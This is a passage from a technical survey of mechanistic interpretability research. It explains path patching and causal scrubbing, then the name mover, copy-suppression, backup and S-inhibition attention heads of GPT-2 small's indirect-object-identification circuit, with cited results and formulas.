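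In *APP*, Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025) used fixed rules instead of judgement to decide which heads to keep. A head joins the circuit if the size of its effect exceeds the average by more than a chosen number of standard deviations, between 1 and 2.5. The threshold is higher for senders in early layers because they are farther from the receiver. If no head has an effect above a small minimum, the search adds nothing for that receiver. Every head that passes becomes a receiver in the next round.

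To save computation, they first scored every head with two pruning methods, which are designed to shrink models. One is a standard method, and the other gives higher scores to heads whose activity differs between the clean and counterfactual prompts. They discarded only the heads that both methods rated as unimportant, which removed 56% of the heads on average over five tasks, in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters. Path patching on the remaining heads took 60% to 93% less time than on the full model and found similar circuits. Pruning could not replace path patching, however, because the circuits from pruning alone were larger at equal performance. This was partly because pruning scores each head separately and ignores how heads interact.

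### Testing a whole set of paths

The backward search looks for small changes that have a large effect. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) take the opposite approach in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*. Their hypotheses are sets of paths from the input to the output that supposedly matter for some behaviour. To test a hypothesis, they feed a different input into all the other paths and check whether the output stays the same.

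Their example is a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, in which each layer adds its result to a running sum, as in a transformer:

$$A(x) = f_0(x) + x, \qquad G(x) = f_1(A(x)) + A(x)$$

The value $A(x)$ appears twice, since both the second layer and the output use it. Changing it in one place would normally change it in the other. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore copy every shared part of the graph until each path has its own copy of the input. The result is a tree, which computes

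$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

When all four inputs are equal, this network computes the same output as the original. The input $x_3$ feeds the path through both layers, $x_2$ the path through the second layer only, $x_1$ the path through the first layer only, and $x_0$ the path that skips both. To test the claim that the second layer doesn't use the first layer's output, researchers change $x_3$ and keep the other three inputs fixed.

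For example, let $f_0(x) = 2x$ and $f_1(u) = u$, with a normal input of 1 and a replacement of 0. The network normally outputs 3 + 3 = 6. With $x_3 = 0$, it outputs $(0 + 1) + 2 + 1 = 4$, so the claim is wrong and leaves 2 of the 6 units unexplained.

To score a hypothesis over many inputs, let $x_r$ be the reference input and $x_c$ the counterfactual one. Let $G_H(x_r, x_c)$ be the output when the important paths receive $x_r$ and the rest receive $x_c$, and let $\delta$ be a measure of how much two outputs differ. The average unexplained effect (AUE) and the average total effect (ATE) are

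$$\text{AUE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\delta\left(G(x_r),\, G_H(x_r, x_c)\right)\right], \qquad \text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\delta\left(G(x_r),\, G(x_c)\right)\right]$$

$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{AUE}}{\text{ATE}}$$

In the example, the score is 1 − 2/6, or 67%. A hypothesis that includes every path scores 100%, and one that includes none scores 0%. The score can be negative if mixing the two inputs disturbs the output more than replacing the input entirely.

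The tree is mainly a way to state hypotheses, because a real model has far too many paths to write out. At each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through one of twelve attention heads or skip them, and then go through the MLP or skip it. This gives $26^{12}$ paths, or almost $10^{17}$, even without counting token positions. Researchers can still run the tests because all the unimportant paths receive the same counterfactual input, so the software computes each shared part once.

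Using the same input everywhere also has a more principled justification. Suppose three components compute the same function and a later one averages their outputs. If all three receive the same counterfactual input, the average is a value the model could normally produce, whereas three different inputs may give an average that never occurs. Two unimportant paths may also cancel each other out, but only when they carry the same input.

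Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on prompts of the form "The organization estimates that [N]-", where N is a number up to 100. The model usually continues these prompts with another number. They added heads to a hypothesis in order of their individual effects. Two heads were enough to recover 72.8% of the loss, and eight of the 144 recovered 98.0%. In their main study, on induction heads in a two-layer model, the first hypothesis explained only 28.2% of the loss, and adding more paths raised this to 73.5%.

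Path patching adapts an idea from Pearl's paper, the path-specific effect. Suppose X affects Y along the path X → Z → W → Y, but X also affects W directly and Z also affects Y directly. Holding Z or W constant would block this path. Pearl instead computes W from the new value of Z and the old value of X, then computes Y from the new value of W and the old value of Z. The effect along the path is the resulting change in Y.

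Z has two values at once in this calculation. In a neural network, researchers can compute Z twice, using the copies of Z in the tree. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that their $G_H$ is Pearl's construction with the counterfactual input flowing along the unimportant paths. If the hypothesis is correct, the effect along those paths should be zero.

### How far the scores can be trusted

A high proportion explained shows that the chosen paths are sufficient, but the model may also use others. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a network that decides by a majority vote among identical components. Any majority of them fixes the result, so a hypothesis that includes only a bare majority scores perfectly while leaving out nearly half of the components. Something similar could happen in language models when several heads supply overlapping evidence and a later step saturates.

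Noising and denoising also require different sets of paths, as Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer recognises the combination. Denoising the path from "Nobel" to the head and the path from "Peace" to the neuron is enough to restore the answer. In the noising test, researchers must also leave the path from the head to the neuron clean, so the required paths make up the whole circuit rather than a cross-section of it.

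The choice of metric can also make a hypothesis look better than it is. If a model is usually right and very confident, its loss on the counterfactual input is enormous, and dividing by such a large total effect gives even a poor hypothesis a score near 100%. Averaging can hide errors too. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit's average logit difference with the model's, so a circuit whose logit difference is too high on some prompts and too low on others could look accurate. The AUE avoids this by measuring the difference on each input before averaging. But comparing averages does cancel the model's general preference for "John" when the prompts are balanced.

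As with ordinary patching, the results depend on the counterfactual prompt. In the experiment with estimates, adding noise to the number made heads 5.6 and 6.1 look important. GPT-2 small normally continued with a number 88.1% of the time, but this fell to 82.5% and 83.9% when Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave the two heads the noisy input. When they replaced the number with a different one, the rate stayed at about 88%. They speculate that these heads help the model recognise that the prompt contains a number, which is true of both prompts in the second test.

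Sometimes no suitable counterfactual exists. In *The Same But Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared the circuits that language models use for English and Chinese. IOI prompts translate easily, but the second task was to put a verb into the past tense. Because Chinese verbs don't change form, there is no wrong form to compare with the right one, so they also used a method that needs no matched pairs.

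Finally, a good score can't prove a hypothesis, even for the kind of prompt tested, because proof by this method would require running every possible input. A sample may miss rare inputs on which the supposedly unimportant paths matter a great deal, and a low average can hide such inputs even when the sample includes them. On a wider range of text, paths that had no effect or cancelled each other out may start to matter.

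### Where information flows and what it means

Path patching can show that head 7.9 affects the prediction through head 9.9's query, but not whether head 7.9 sends the repeated name, that name's position or something else. In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a stricter test for hypotheses that specify both which parts of the model matter and what each part represents.

One of its examples is a network that reads three numbers, with the hypothesis that component A represents whether the first number is greater than 3. If so, A's activation on (5, 6, 7) should be interchangeable with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both. The test works backward from the output and makes many such swaps in a single run. If a part doesn't matter under the hypothesis, the test replaces its activation with one from a random input. For IOI, if the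 hypothesis is that a head at S2 sends only the position of the first "John", researchers could take the head's output from any prompt in which the repeated name first appears in the same position.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe path patching as a simpler special case of causal scrubbing that involves no claims about what the components represent. Each path patching test uses only two inputs, while a test of one of Redwood's causal scrubbing hypotheses combined up to 51.

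More specific explanations are harder to confirm. Redwood Research tested an explanation of a small model that checks whether brackets are balanced. Two broader versions of the explanation recovered 88% and 84% of the model's performance, while the full version recovered 72%. Buck Shlegeris, who worked on both causal scrubbing and the IOI paper, later called the method's results on IOI "mediocre" and said the negative results had led the team to give up interpretability research. According to another comment on the post, the method has worked fairly well on toy models, such as networks trained to do modular arithmetic.

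It is also unclear how high a score should be. A few months after publication, the team acknowledged in a comment that they didn't really know what a score of 20% or 50% meant. They suggested checking whether an explanation is useful for something else, such as finding inputs that make the model fail. The same uncertainty applies to the proportion explained in path patching.

Most researchers use path patching to locate heads and other experiments to work out what the heads do. Zhang and colleagues, for example, combined path patching with logit attribution, which shows which words a head's output makes more likely, and with tests designed for particular kinds of head. At each step of their search, Wang and colleagues examined where the newly found heads attended and then tested a specific guess about their function.

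## Name mover heads and the heads that oppose or replace them

A name mover head attends from END to a name earlier in the sentence and raises that name's logit. In the example about Mary and John, it attends mostly to "Mary", which makes "Mary" the more likely next word. GPT-2 small has three main name movers: heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. Two other heads, the negative name movers, lower the logit of the name they attend to. Eight more heads, the backup name movers, do much of the copying when the three main ones are removed.

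### Evidence that name movers copy names

In the first step of their backward search, Wang and colleagues found that only a few heads, all in the last layers, had a large direct effect on the logits. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference a lot, while patching heads 10.7 or 11.10 raised it.

This result doesn't show how the heads affect the logits. A head could raise the logit difference by attending to "John" and making "John" less likely. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found a head in GPT-2 medium that does this. But the three heads in GPT-2 small put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the IO name.

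Attention only shows where a head reads, though. A head could attend to "Mary" and copy something else, such as the position of the name. Wang and colleagues therefore compared each head's attention to a name with how far its output points in that name's direction:

$$\langle h(X),\, W_U[\text{name}] \rangle$$

Here $h(X)$ is the head's output at END on prompt $X$, and $W_U[\text{name}]$ is the vector that the unembedding matrix uses to compute the name's logit. A larger product means the head adds more to that logit. Over 500 samples, the correlation between attention and this product was above 0.81 for both the IO and S names. So the more the heads attend to either name, the more they raise its logit. The product leaves out the final normalisation, but approximations that included it gave similar correlations.

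The correlation still can't show whether the heads copy names in general or only in sentences like these, because by layer 9 the vector at "Mary" may contain information that earlier heads added, such as which words came before it.

### The copy score

To fill this gap, Wang and colleagues tested each head's OV matrix, which determines what the head writes, separately from its attention. They computed a copy score in four steps:

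1. Run the model on a prompt and take the residual stream at a name's position just after the first MLP. Only one layer of heads has acted by then, so the vector contains little information about the rest of the sentence.
2. Multiply this vector by the head's OV matrix. The result is what the head would write if it put all its attention on that name.
3. Convert the result into logits, using the unembedding matrix and the final normalisation.
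4. Check whether the original name is among the five tokens with the highest logits, out of 50,257.

The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples that pass this check. All three name movers scored above 95%, while an average head scored below 20%. A head that only made names in general more likely would usually fail, because other names could fill the top five places ahead of the particular name being checked.

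The starting point matters because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to compute logits. If step 1 used the raw embedding, a head could pass by leaving its input almost unchanged. Later layers also seem to rely little on the raw embedding. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) subtracted the raw embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP, and the model's loss on web text fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.

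The copy score involves no attention, so it can't explain why the heads choose "Mary" over "John". That choice depends on the S-inhibition heads, which send the name movers information about the repeated name and its position. (Head 9.9 also receives different inputs in ABBA and BABA prompts.)

Name mover heads also copy tokens that aren't names. Wang and colleagues ran the model on 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens again. Most of the name movers and their backups raised the logit of the correct next token, even though these sequences have no grammar and no giver or receiver. "Name mover" therefore describes what the heads do in IOI, and their role in ordinary text is probably broader.

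### Negative name movers

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to names from END, as the name movers do, but the more they attend to a name, the more they lower its logit. Wang and colleagues recomputed the copy score with each head's OV matrix multiplied by −1. This negative copy score was 98% for the two heads, compared with 12% for an average head.

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 can each lower the circuit's logit difference on IOI by at least 0.8 on their own. When Wang and colleagues ran the circuit with neither head, the logit difference was 4.07. It was 3.13 with only 10.7 present and 3.27 with only 11.10 present.

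Wang and colleagues guessed that training produces heads that lower the right answer's probability because these heads help the model hedge. A language model's training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. Raising the probability of "Mary" from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces the loss by only about 0.1 when "Mary" is correct. But if every other word becomes ten times less likely as a result, the loss rises by 2.3 when one of them is correct. A head that limits the model's confidence could therefore reduce the average loss, even though it hurts performance on IOI.

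### Copy suppression

McDougall and colleagues studied what head 10.7 does in ordinary text. They concluded that its main job is copy suppression, which has three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which makes other words, including the correct "war", more likely.

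On an IOI prompt, the name movers predict "Mary", and head 10.7 responds by lowering the score for "Mary". This works against the right answer because copying an earlier word happens to be correct in IOI.

To test the third step, McDougall and colleagues computed what the head would output if it attended only to a given token. For 84.7% of GPT-2's vocabulary, that token was among the ten whose logits fell the most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". To test the second step, they gave the head a query in the direction of one predicted token and compared the attention scores of every possible earlier token. The matching token had the highest score for 95.7% of the vocabulary. The match was much weaker when the query represented the current token rather than the predicted one, so the head doesn't simply attend to earlier copies of the current token.

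They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression. For each prediction, they kept the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. From that output, they kept only the part that lowered those tokens' logits. This preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions over a large sample of web text, measured by KL divergence.

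The figure depends on the test, and falls to 45% if the measure is the absolute change in loss on each token. The same procedure preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads, although none scored as high as head 10.7. A stricter version, in which the head's attention could depend only on how strongly the model was predicting each earlier token, preserved 25%. There is strong evidence that head 10.7 suppresses copying, but the researchers can't fully predict when or by how much.

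The copy suppression and hedging accounts could both be right, since the first describes what the head does and the second is a guess about why it exists. McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 reduces the model's overconfidence more than any other head. But they note that this could be a side effect, and the head may have formed to correct earlier heads that copy too readily. They also considered whether such heads compensate for using the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which tends to make a model repeat the current token. That can't be the whole explanation, because they also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which use separate matrices.

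### Backup name movers

Knocking out all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%. When Wang and colleagues repeated path patching on the model without them, heads that had previously contributed little had the largest positive effects, and head 10.7 had switched from lowering the logit difference to raising it.

They selected eight of these heads, each with an effect above 2% and no other role in the circuit, and called them backup name movers. The cutoff was arbitrary, and the eight heads behave quite differently from one another in the intact model.

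| Heads | Behaviour before the knockout |
|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | Attend to names and copy them much like the name movers |
| 10.2, 11.9 | Attend equally to the IO name and S1, and copy both |
| 11.2 | Attends more to S1 and mostly copies the S name |
| 9.7 | Attends to S2 (the paper's main text describes it as copying this name, but its appendix describes it as writing against it) |

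A head that copies both names equally adds about the same amount to each name's logit and hardly changes the difference between them. It helps only if its attention shifts towards the IO name, so its behaviour in the intact model gives little sign that it can act as a backup.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this shift in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. On their prompts, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29 and raised the total direct contribution of the eight backups from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

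They also checked whether the change in the backups causes the recovery. After removing the name movers, they held the backups' outputs at their values from the intact model, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. This drop is only about half the increase in the backups' direct contribution, probably because other components compensated in turn.

Gong and colleagues used the same idea to search for backups without knowing the right answer to the prompts. For each head, they measured how much the model's output changed when they removed that head alone, and how much it changed when the name movers were already missing. The score is the difference:

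$$\text{score}(u) = \text{effect of removing } u \text{ without the name movers} - \text{effect of removing } u \text{ from the intact model}$$

The score ranked a published backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, where chance is 50%. Ordinary single-head ablation did so 60% of the time, and the best method that used only the intact model did so 67% of the time. When three other heads that did similar damage at similar depths were removed first instead of the name movers, the score's rate was only 40%. The backups therefore respond specifically to the loss of the name movers, not to damage in general.

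The published list may not be the best one. Holding the eight highest-scoring heads at their intact outputs caused a drop of 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the eight heads on the published list.

### Why the other heads respond

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define it as the difference between how much a logit actually changes after an ablation and how much it would change if only the head's direct contribution disappeared:

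$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head contributes 0.5 directly to the correct token's logit, and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

In IOI, much of the self-repair comes from the negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10. When the name movers stop writing "Mary", these heads have less copying to suppress, so they stop lowering the right answer's logit. McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers and measured how much each later head's direct contribution rose. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total rise.

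When the name movers write a name, the negative heads attend to that name more and the backup heads attend to it less. Without the name movers, the negative heads attend to "Mary" less, while the backup heads attend to it more and copy it. Both changes raise the logit difference.

It's still unclear which part of the name movers' output the backups respond to. When McDougall and colleagues removed the direction that raises the logit of "Mary" from this output before it reached the later heads' queries, most of the backups hardly changed. These backups must therefore respond to something else in the output that indicates another head has already copied the name. The negative heads also rely partly on this unidentified information.

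In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the later heads don't switch on after an ablation at all. Instead, they always respond in proportion to the name movers' signal, and ablation reveals this by changing the signal. To test the idea, they used pairs of prompts with the two names exchanged and mixed the activations of heads 9.6 and 9.9 from both prompts:

$$a(\lambda) = \frac{1+\lambda}{2}\,a_{\text{original}} + \frac{1-\lambda}{2}\,a_{\text{exchanged}}$$

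At $\lambda = 1$ the two heads have their normal activations, at $\lambda = -1$ they have those from the other prompt, and at $\lambda = 0$ they favour neither name. If a later head $r$ responds proportionally, its contribution to the logit difference should follow a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Of the ten circuit heads in layers 10 and 11, seven followed such a line. All seven had a negative slope $\gamma_r$, so they contributed more as the name movers' signal weakened. Head 10.7 had by far the steepest slope, at −0.886, followed by the backup head 11.2 at −0.127. The third name mover, 10.0, also had a negative slope, so it partly acts as a backup for the other two.

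Head 11.10's response wasn't linear at first, because it gets much of its information about the name movers through 10.7. When Ahmad and colleagues also controlled 10.7, the response became nearly linear. McDougall and colleagues had found a similar link between the two heads in ordinary text. Once 10.7 has suppressed a token, 11.10 suppresses it less, and if 10.7 is removed, 11.10 can partly compensate.

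A head can have a negative slope and still raise the logit difference. For example, a backup head has a negative slope if it adds 0.1 to the logit difference when the name movers work and 0.3 when they don't. The result is therefore compatible with Gong and colleagues' finding that the backups already contributed 0.57 in the intact model.

The proportional account fits the negative heads better than the backups. Heads 10.1 and 10.6, two of the backups that most resemble name movers, barely responded. The experiment left head 10.0 active, which made it a milder test than removing all three name movers. These backups may respond only to a larger loss. The response also levelled off when the researchers pushed the signal beyond its normal range. Within that range, they checked that the responses were smooth but didn't rule out smooth relationships that aren't proportional.

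### What single-head ablation can miss

Because of self-repair, researchers who remove one head at a time can underestimate the importance of both the name movers and their backups. To find both groups, they can measure a head's direct effect as well as its total effect, and remove heads in groups as well as individually.

Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is a manageable problem for finding circuits. They removed individual heads from several families of models and measured the effects on ordinary text. Self-repair was common in later layers but usually incomplete. A few heads matter far more than the rest, so an important head will often still stand out even after other heads partly compensate for its removal. However, a cutoff may misclassify borderline heads. The amount of repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the correct token's logit went up after they removed a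 head that had been raising it.

Part of the repair doesn't involve other heads or MLPs at all. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head often makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. Let $S$ be the divisor before the ablation and $S'$ the divisor after it. If nothing else changes, then

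$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If the correct token's logit is 15 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the first term adds 0.3, enough to hide the loss of a fairly important head. As a rough guide, Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average.

Normalisation matters less for IOI because the logit difference is much smaller than the logits. The same 2% change adds only 0.07 to a difference of 3.5. When Gong and colleagues checked this by keeping the divisors fixed, the published backup heads kept about 80% of their increase in importance, and the method separated them from other heads even better than before.

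*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, a 2025 study of models fine-tuned on IOI, reports that the self-repair of head 9.9 increased during fine-tuning. Comparing the effect of ablating 9.9 before and after fine-tuning could mislead, because the heads that compensate for it change too.

### Does dropout cause self-repair?

Wang and colleagues suggested that backup name mover heads exist because of dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some activations to zero. A model trained this way has to work with parts of its computation missing, so it might learn to keep spare heads. The researchers had no direct evidence for this, and later work has found evidence against it.

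*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. The researchers gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time. Later attention layers often increased their contribution to the answer's logit, and later MLPs that had been lowering that logit did so less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit.

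This shows that self-repair can develop without dropout, and McGrath and colleagues concluded that it disproves the dropout hypothesis. But they removed whole layers and used a different task, so dropout could still have produced the name mover backups in GPT-2 small.

A closer comparison comes from Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, who removed name-copying heads from Pythia models on IOI prompts. Pythia models were also trained without dropout, according to McDougall and colleagues. Gupta and colleagues split the result into parts that add up exactly:

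$$\text{harm} = \text{deficit} - \text{release} - \text{backup} - \text{normalisation}$$

The harm is the fall in the logit difference, and the deficit is the direct contribution of the removed heads. Release is how much copy suppression weakens, backup is the net change in all other heads and MLPs, and normalisation is the effect of the final rescaling. Models of different sizes were compared by their estimated harm at the same deficit of 0.5.

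| | Pythia 410M | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Deficit | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total repair | about 0.55 | about 0.12 |
| Harm | about −0.05 | about 0.38 |
| Share of the deficit left after release | about 27% | nearly 90% |
| Copy suppression in the intact model | 1.1 logits | 0.2 logits |

The smaller model made up for slightly more than the whole loss, while the larger one made up for only about a quarter of it. Both figures come from setting the heads' outputs to zero, which can disrupt a model in other ways. But the smaller model also compensated when Gupta and colleagues only reduced the precision of ten heads' weights. Those heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70, while the logit difference fell by 0.54.

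Dropout therefore isn't needed for self-repair, even on IOI. It may still have strengthened the backup heads in GPT-2 small. To find out, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models with and without dropout.

Weak evidence suggests that dropout may also discourage a related behaviour. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that each layer tends to partly reverse what the previous layer wrote, even when nothing has been removed from the model. This happened in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, but not in GPT-2 or Phi, and they suggest that dropout might explain the two exceptions. The evidence is weak because model families differ in many other ways, and because reversing the previous layer isn't the same as replacing a missing head.

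If dropout isn't the cause, it's puzzling that a model would learn to compensate for damage it never undergoes. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would make spare ones useful. Rushing and Nanda consider what they call the iterative inference hypothesis, in which many layers can do the same job and each does whatever earlier layers have left undone. A backup head would then be an ordinary name mover that usually runs after earlier heads have already copied the name.

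Some evidence supports this idea. Rushing and Nanda observed the backup heads moving names in ordinary text with no ablation. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, the backup heads started moving names on IOI prompts too. But previous token heads and induction heads don't seem to have such replacements, so the idea can't apply to every kind of head.

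Copy suppression may have a separate origin. Gupta and colleagues estimated the logit difference after each layer and found that in the four smaller Pythia models it rose above its final value and then fell. In the two largest, it was highest at the output. They suggest that smaller models favour the answer too strongly in their middle layers and learn suppression to correct this. Self-repair would then be partly a side effect, because removing the heads that cause the excess also removes the need to correct it. The excess and the strength of suppression broadly rose and fell together during training, but the researchers didn't test whether changing one would change the other.

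## S-inhibition heads and the two signals they send

S-inhibition heads attend from END to S2, the second "John", and make the name movers attend more to "Mary" than to "John". GPT-2 small has four of these heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10). They send two signals, a token signal that identifies the repeated name and a position signal that carries information about where that name first appeared.

### How path patching found the heads

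Name movers copy whichever name they attend to, so the choice between "Mary" and "John" depends on their query at END and their keys at the two names. Information only moves forward through the text, so the keys are the same whether the sentence continues with "John gave" or "Mary gave". Only the query can reflect which name is repeated. Wang and colleagues used a looser version of this argument when they chose the queries as the next receivers.

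Patching the path from each head to the name movers' queries caused a clear drop in the logit difference for four heads. Patching all four at once made the name movers attend more to S1 and less to the IO name. The four heads put an average of 0.51 of their attention on S2.

Some S-inhibition heads are easy to miss because they work together and each has a small effect. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) reports that a fast approximate search left some of them out when it was limited to a small circuit.

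### Separating the two signals

The name movers could avoid the first "John" in two ways. Their query could contain the name "John" and lower the score of any key that matches it, or it could mark the second name in the sentence as the one to avoid, whatever that name is. On an ordinary prompt, both methods avoid the same word.

To separate the two signals, Wang and colleagues ran the model on an IOI prompt but replaced the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads with their outputs from another prompt. They used ordinary activation patching, which lets the name movers and their backups respond to changes in one another's outputs. The other prompt kept or reversed the position of the repeated name, and kept, randomised or reversed its identity. The table shows the six combinations for an original prompt with the names "Mary and John … John". The last column comes from a formula explained below.

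| Names in the other prompt | Position signal | Token signal | Logit difference | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John | original | original | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| Alice and Bob … Bob | original | random | 2.45 | 2.31 |
| John and Mary … Mary | original | reversed | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| John and Mary … John | reversed | original | −0.99 | −1.32 |
| Alice and Bob … Alice | reversed | random | −1.96 | −2.31 |
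| Mary and John … Mary | reversed | reversed | −3.16 | −3.30 |

Both signals affect the model's prediction, but when they conflict, as in the third and fourth rows, the model follows the position signal. When both are reversed, the model prefers "John" almost as strongly as it normally prefers "Mary", and the name movers attend to S1 and copy it.

The formula treats the two effects as a simple sum:

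$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

Here $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random one and −1 for the reversed one. Reversing the position signal therefore changes the logit difference by about 4.6, and reversing the token signal changes it by about 2.0.

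The average error over the six rows is 0.28, or about 8% of the baseline (Wang and colleagues give 7%). All six measured values are higher than the formula predicts, so the errors aren't random. Adding 0.28 to each prediction reduces the average error to 0.10. This constant would represent a small preference for the IO name that doesn't depend on what the four heads send, perhaps because other heads also supply some information about the repetition.

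*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) supports the same division with measurements at name mover 10.0, which receives the signals. The study split the heads' outputs into parts that represent the IO name, the S name and the position, and measured how much each part contributed to the name mover's query. The S-inhibition heads contributed through the position and the S name, but not significantly through the IO name. Head 10.0 received information about the IO name from the two name movers in layer 9 instead.

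The six-prompt experiment separates the two signals through the choice of prompts, but still replaces each head's entire output. Separating the signals inside the heads is harder, and Mueller and colleagues made this one of the tests in their benchmark. They describe the signals as variables in a small causal model, and score a method by how closely GPT-2's logits match the causal model's predictions when the same change is made to both.

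### What the position signal encodes

"Position" could mean the token's place in the whole text, its distance from S2, or whether it is the first or second name. Wang and colleagues tested the first by taking the S-inhibition heads' outputs from prompts with a longer opening. The logit difference went from 3.56 to 3.57, so the absolute position doesn't matter. The distance between S1 and S2 was the same in both sets of prompts, and they expected this distance to make up most of the signal. They didn't test that, but called it one of the most interesting directions for further work.

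In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder for each layer of GPT-2 small, using the combined output of that layer's attention heads. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a long list. In layer 5, which feeds the S-inhibition heads, they removed the features at S2 one at a time. Hundreds of features were active there on at least one prompt, but only three lowered the logit difference by more than 0.2 on average when removed.

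All three features respond to a repeated token. Two respond when the token's first occurrence came before "and", and they mattered most on BABA prompts ("John and Mary … John"). The third responds when the first occurrence came after "and", and it mattered most on ABBA prompts. The same three features stood out when Kissane and colleagues patched individual features on the path to the S-inhibition heads' values.

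They then checked the idea without the autoencoder. They replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at S2 with those from a very different prompt, with different names, an extra sentence at the start and extra text between S1 and S2. The two prompts shared only whether the repeated name first came before or after "and". The model kept 93% of its logit difference, where 0% is the result of setting these outputs to zero. This result rules out distance as the main content of the signal.

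The remaining possibility was a general marker for the first or second name, with no special role for "and". To test this, they took the outputs from a prompt that differed only in using "alongside" instead of "and". The model kept just 43% of its logit difference, even though this was a much smaller change to the prompt. With five other substitutes, it kept between 29% ("including") and 68% ("plus").

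The evidence is strong that the signal depends on which side of "and" a name is on, but it doesn't support Kissane and colleagues' conclusion that this alone determines the signal. A substantial part of the logit difference remained after every substitution. Some of this could come from the token signal, since the names hadn't changed, and GPT-2 may treat "plus" as a kind of "and". But a weaker marker of name order could also explain it. The experiments also did not intervene on layers 0 and 3, which contain other heads that detect the repetition.

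The original 2022 templates could not have settled the question, because the order of the names, which side of "and" a name is on, and the token after S1 nearly always change together. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) therefore treats these three features as equivalent.

### Inhibiting one name or boosting the other

The name "S-inhibition" may describe only half of what these heads do. Kissane and colleagues traced one route from the features in layer 5 through head 8.6 to the query of name mover 9.9. They measured how each feature changed the score that 9.9 gives to the second name in the sentence. The features lowered that score on ABBA prompts, where the second name is "John", and raised it on BABA prompts, where the second name is "Mary". So on BABA prompts head 8.6 works partly by boosting the correct name.

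Eight pairs of features, each with one from the query and one from the key, explained 62% of the variation in these scores over 100 prompts. The key features respond to names that follow "and", which lets the query match those names.

With only two candidate names, boosting one is much like suppressing the other. Attention weights come from a softmax, so adding an amount to Mary's score or subtracting it from John's has the same effect on the ratio between their weights. The two would differ in how much attention is left for the other words in the sentence.

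The autoencoders poorly reconstructed the outputs of layers 7 and 8, which contain the S-inhibition heads. The features therefore show what the heads read at S2 and, through the weights of head 8.6, what effect that should have, but they don't directly show what the heads write.

### Reading the signal from the weights

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, approached the heads' output from the other side, by looking at the weights. They measured how strongly one head's output feeds another with the composition score:

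$$\text{CS}(W_1, W_2) = \frac{\lVert W_1 W_2 \rVert_F}{\lVert W_1 \rVert_F\,\lVert W_2 \rVert_F}$$

Here $W_1$ is the OV matrix that the earlier head writes with, $W_2$ is the matrix that the later head reads with (for a name mover's attention, its QK matrix), and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A high score means that $W_2$ responds to the directions in which $W_1$ writes.

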